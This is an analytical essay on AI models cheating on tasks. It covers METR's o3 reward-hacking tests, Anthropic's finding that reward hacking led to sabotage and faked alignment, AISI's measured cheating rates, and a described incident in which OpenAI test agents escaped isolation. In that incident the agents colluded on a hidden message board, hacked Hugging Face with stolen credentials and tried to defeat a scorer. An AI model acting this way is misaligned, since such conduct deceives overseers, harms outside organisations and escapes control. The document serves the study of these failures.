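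METR also tried making the rules plainer. On one task, it added one of four instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, spelled out the kind of exception that King Midas left out of his wish. It made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Even when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, though METR suspected that the model could tell the story was contrived.

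How often this happens depends heavily on the task. On HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, METR caught an earlier version of o3 cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common (at least 30 per cent of runs), and on one task o3 eventually cheated every time. METR suggests this was partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made loopholes easier to find and may have led it to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

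METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way, although it paid its human testers more for higher scores. Testers could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios and found that their behavior varied a great deal with the wording of the prompt. Results for one model on one task therefore don't show that instructions never help.

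### What a model learns from cheating

METR warns that penalizing a model in training whenever a checker catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the checker misses. It thinks developers would do better to use the checker to find flaws in their tests and then fix them.

Learning to cheat in training may also lead a model to behave badly in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious people and to pretend to share its developers' aims, though the training rewarded neither. When the researchers had it work on code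 for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

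The model cheated to earn its score in both versions, but it had permission in only one. As in the earlier experiment with insecure code, permission seems to have largely kept the model from generalizing from the cheating to its wider character.

The study partly supports the sceptics, because it shows that a model's understanding of what people want can affect how the model turns out. But understanding that people did not want it to cheat made the model worse, rather than better as the sceptics hope, because the training rewarded cheating. The researchers had also chosen tasks with known flaws and told the model about the cheats beforehand, so the experiment shows that training can have this effect, but not how often ordinary training does.

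### Five models and a set of rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has looked for cheating in its tests of cybersecurity skills. A model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated environment, and the rules limit how it may do so. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automatic monitor checked the record of each run, and AISI compared its verdicts with examples people had identified by hand. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

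All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* give the same rates, from 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
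| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but it is less likely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

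The rates don't show how often the models knew they were breaking a rule. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. In many cases the chain of thought didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any about the action the monitor flagged.

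But AISI also found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. It quotes examples from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, as well as cases in which the same models considered the question and held back. Some of Sol's 12.6 per cent therefore consists of attempts that it recognized as cheating, but AISI's evidence doesn't show how many, so the whole figure shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which Sol knowingly defies its instructions.

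### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI described these actions as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

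At first it was unclear whether the agents knew they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they might not have considered it cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a fuller answer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6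 Sol.

Each agent's instructions clearly required it to exploit its target through one particular flaw and said it would fail if it used any other approach. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those answers for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They spent days trying to defeat this nonexistent check, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about it.

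METR had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table shows five of the seven that the model identified:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or credentials | 66 |
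| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them seemed to do this mainly to understand the scorer. Many had no clear plan for how Hugging Face would help and were just looking for something useful.

The agents' concern about the scorer is evidence that they knew what the test's designers wanted. An agent that thought any method was acceptable would have had no reason to make it look as if it had used the permitted one. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions.

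METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended. It found no agents in those samples that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

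### Agents that had doubts

A few agents acted on their doubts. One worked out that another agent was probably behind some malicious activity and decided to avoid it altogether. Another could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risks, though it kept using credentials it had no right to.

In July, Astral Codex Ten had asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. METR describes a related case in which an agent thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. The agent worried that this might count as manipulation, so it asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email, and the first agent obeyed. At least two agents thus drew the line at possible manipulation, which is strange because they were already breaking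 into a company's computers.

METR found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for a few hours joined the attack. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and another noticed that there was no user to tell. OpenAI was partly at fault for not giving the agents an obvious way to raise a concern, but METR saw no agent look for one. Russell's ideal assistant treats its own doubt as a reason to ask people what they want, whereas these agents sometimes asked each other instead.

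METR describes several weaknesses in its account at length. The transcripts were so long that it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have been deceptive without METR noticing. METR had no time to check the reasons in the table carefully. OpenAI chose which dates to include and could remove confidential information, although METR thought that nothing removed without explanation was important to its conclusions. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the finding that the agents were interested in the scorer, which is unlikely to be an error because that interest also appears in thousands of their messages.

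The transcripts also came only from agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. METR didn't study the others, so we can't conclude from its work that they behaved honestly.

### Impossible tasks

Several of the worst cases began with an impossible task. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete, not noticing that the agent couldn't do it without internet access or the files it needed. The agent thought about the problem for a long time, then tried to get access that OpenAI had not given it. Something similar happened when AISI misconfigured a test. The model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own systems from outside that it set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

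The earlier rule for when training favours honesty helps explain why impossible tasks are dangerous. Honest work scores *h* on average and cheating scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of cheats that a checker catches. On an impossible task *h* is 0, so cheating scores higher unless the checker catches every cheat, in which case the two score the same.

Developers can change this by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports that it can't do the task. If the credit is *r*, then:

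training favours an honest report only if c > 1 − r

If an honest report earns half marks, a checker must catch more than half of the cheats for honesty to score better than cheating. But developers must also know which tasks are impossible, or agents will learn to give up on the hard ones, and in these cases the developers did not know.

This concerns training, and ExploitGym was a test. But OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack had been in training during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. It may have learned then that such methods work. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the origins of the behaviour from the investigation, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

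### Three readings of the incident

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called the incident a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in ways nobody intended. He acknowledged that a security test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and that a better test environment might have contained the agents. But he compared the AI to the paperclip maximizer, which was also "only doing what it was told".

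He wrote this before METR's report appeared, and assumed that the prompt didn't warn against breaking into other companies to steal the answers. The prompt may not have mentioned other companies, but it ruled out every method except one. The incident therefore fits his explanation better than his comparison. An order for as many paperclips as possible leaves out the things people care about, whereas the agents broke a rule in their instructions.

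Wanting to succeed at a task also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ended their own runs early, or took risks that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents thought they would be disqualified anyway and had little to lose, but one with a great deal of time left hesitated until the others persuaded it. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. If so, a habit that developers wanted helped turn many small attempts at cheating into a large one. This behavior is hard to explain as that of a machine with one goal.

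An essay in Social Europe also compares the incident to the paperclip maximizer, but concludes that the agents were obeying rather than rebelling, because they broke out to serve an assigned goal better. On this view, a real agent can set its own goals and refuse a task because of its own values. Such an agent would have questioned an absurd assignment, or escaped to be free. The essay attributes the few refusals to statistical variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

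"Obedience" is a poor description of agents that knowingly broke the rules of their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They pursued the result they thought would earn a pass rather than the work OpenAI had asked for. They also wrongly believed in a scorer that would read their transcripts, and the essay blames this misunderstanding too. But that was a mistake about how OpenAI would check their work, not about what OpenAI wanted.

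The essay's argument about the refusals is stronger. If one copy of a model declines on ethical grounds while hundreds of others carry on, its objection isn't a settled principle of that model. The reasoning may still have affected the run where it occurred, but nobody could rely on it for safety. Whether the agents had "real agency" matters less to the paperclip story than the essay suggests. Bostrom's machine doesn't want freedom for its own sake either, and the essay agrees that an instrument without goals of its own could be extremely dangerous.

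Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks both the companies and their critics have exaggerated. He says that either the agents had permission to reach Hugging Face or the restrictions weren't good enough, and he blames OpenAI for failing to restrict them properly. He argues that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server, rather than "cheating" or "hacking". He also objects to commentators who described the agents as a society or a civilization, and complains that such talk repeats the companies' advertising about how powerful their systems are.

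Higgins is right that the restrictions were weak, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards failed. He is also right that METR could not examine them, because its agreement excluded the question. But weak restrictions only explain how the agents got as far as they did, not why they tried, and METR had come partly to investigate the agents' reasoning. Higgins also says that the agents coordinated as OpenAI had instructed them to, but METR found that OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

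His criticism applies better to another mistake, treating the engineers' failures as irrelevant. LeCun and Pinker expect competent people to test a system before they trust it with power. OpenAI was testing this one and hadn't put it in charge of anything, but the test itself caused the damage, after OpenAI's staff had missed some early signs. In late June, a monitoring tool had led them to agents misusing the same internal system to communicate, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run.

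### What recognition is worth

When a model writes that it is breaking a rule, it may be repeating what people in its training data say when they cheat, and the statement may have little to do with why it acts. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes an incident at Anthropic that gives slightly more direct evidence. Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking while researchers were trying out a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words. The tool's output suggested that Mythos was thinking about how to cover its tracks, although it had not written this down. Alexander takes this as proof that an AI can know it is breaking the rules and carry on. But the tool could have misread the model, and a single case is little evidence of how common this is.

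Researchers can change what a model knows about people's wishes and see whether its behaviour changes. METR told o3, a finished model, not to cheat, which made almost no difference on that task. When Anthropic's researchers gave a different model permission to cheat during training, the rest of its behaviour changed a great deal. Together, these results suggest that knowing what people want can shape a model while it is learning, but may have little influence later on a habit that training has already rewarded.

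METR found no cheating in more than 99 per cent of o3's runs on the larger set of tasks, and AISI's monitor found none in 86 to 92 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Some of those runs probably contained cheating that nobody noticed, and in others the model may have failed the task. METR also points out that tests like its own are more like the training that teaches models to get high scores than the training that teaches them to follow instructions. A person who asks for help with a letter gives the model much less opportunity to cheat, and there is usually no score.

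Cheating on a test is also very different from pursuing one goal above everything else. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to pass, but they also helped one another, respected a veto and occasionally declined to do something they thought was wrong. They aimed most of their deception at an automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. Those that ended their own runs were not trying to stay switched on, but this is compatible with the coffee robot's reasoning. The robot has a reason to stay switched on only while it can still get the coffee, and most of these agents believed they had already lost their chance.

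In 2025, METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", because the models described what they were doing and their tricks were easy to spot. A year later, agents with a similar disposition and much greater ability broke into another company. AISI argues more generally that cheating can become more harmful without becoming more frequent, because a more capable model can do more damage each time. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents that broke in would have done something worse in other circumstances, and nobody has reported testing whether they would have resisted an attempt to stop them.
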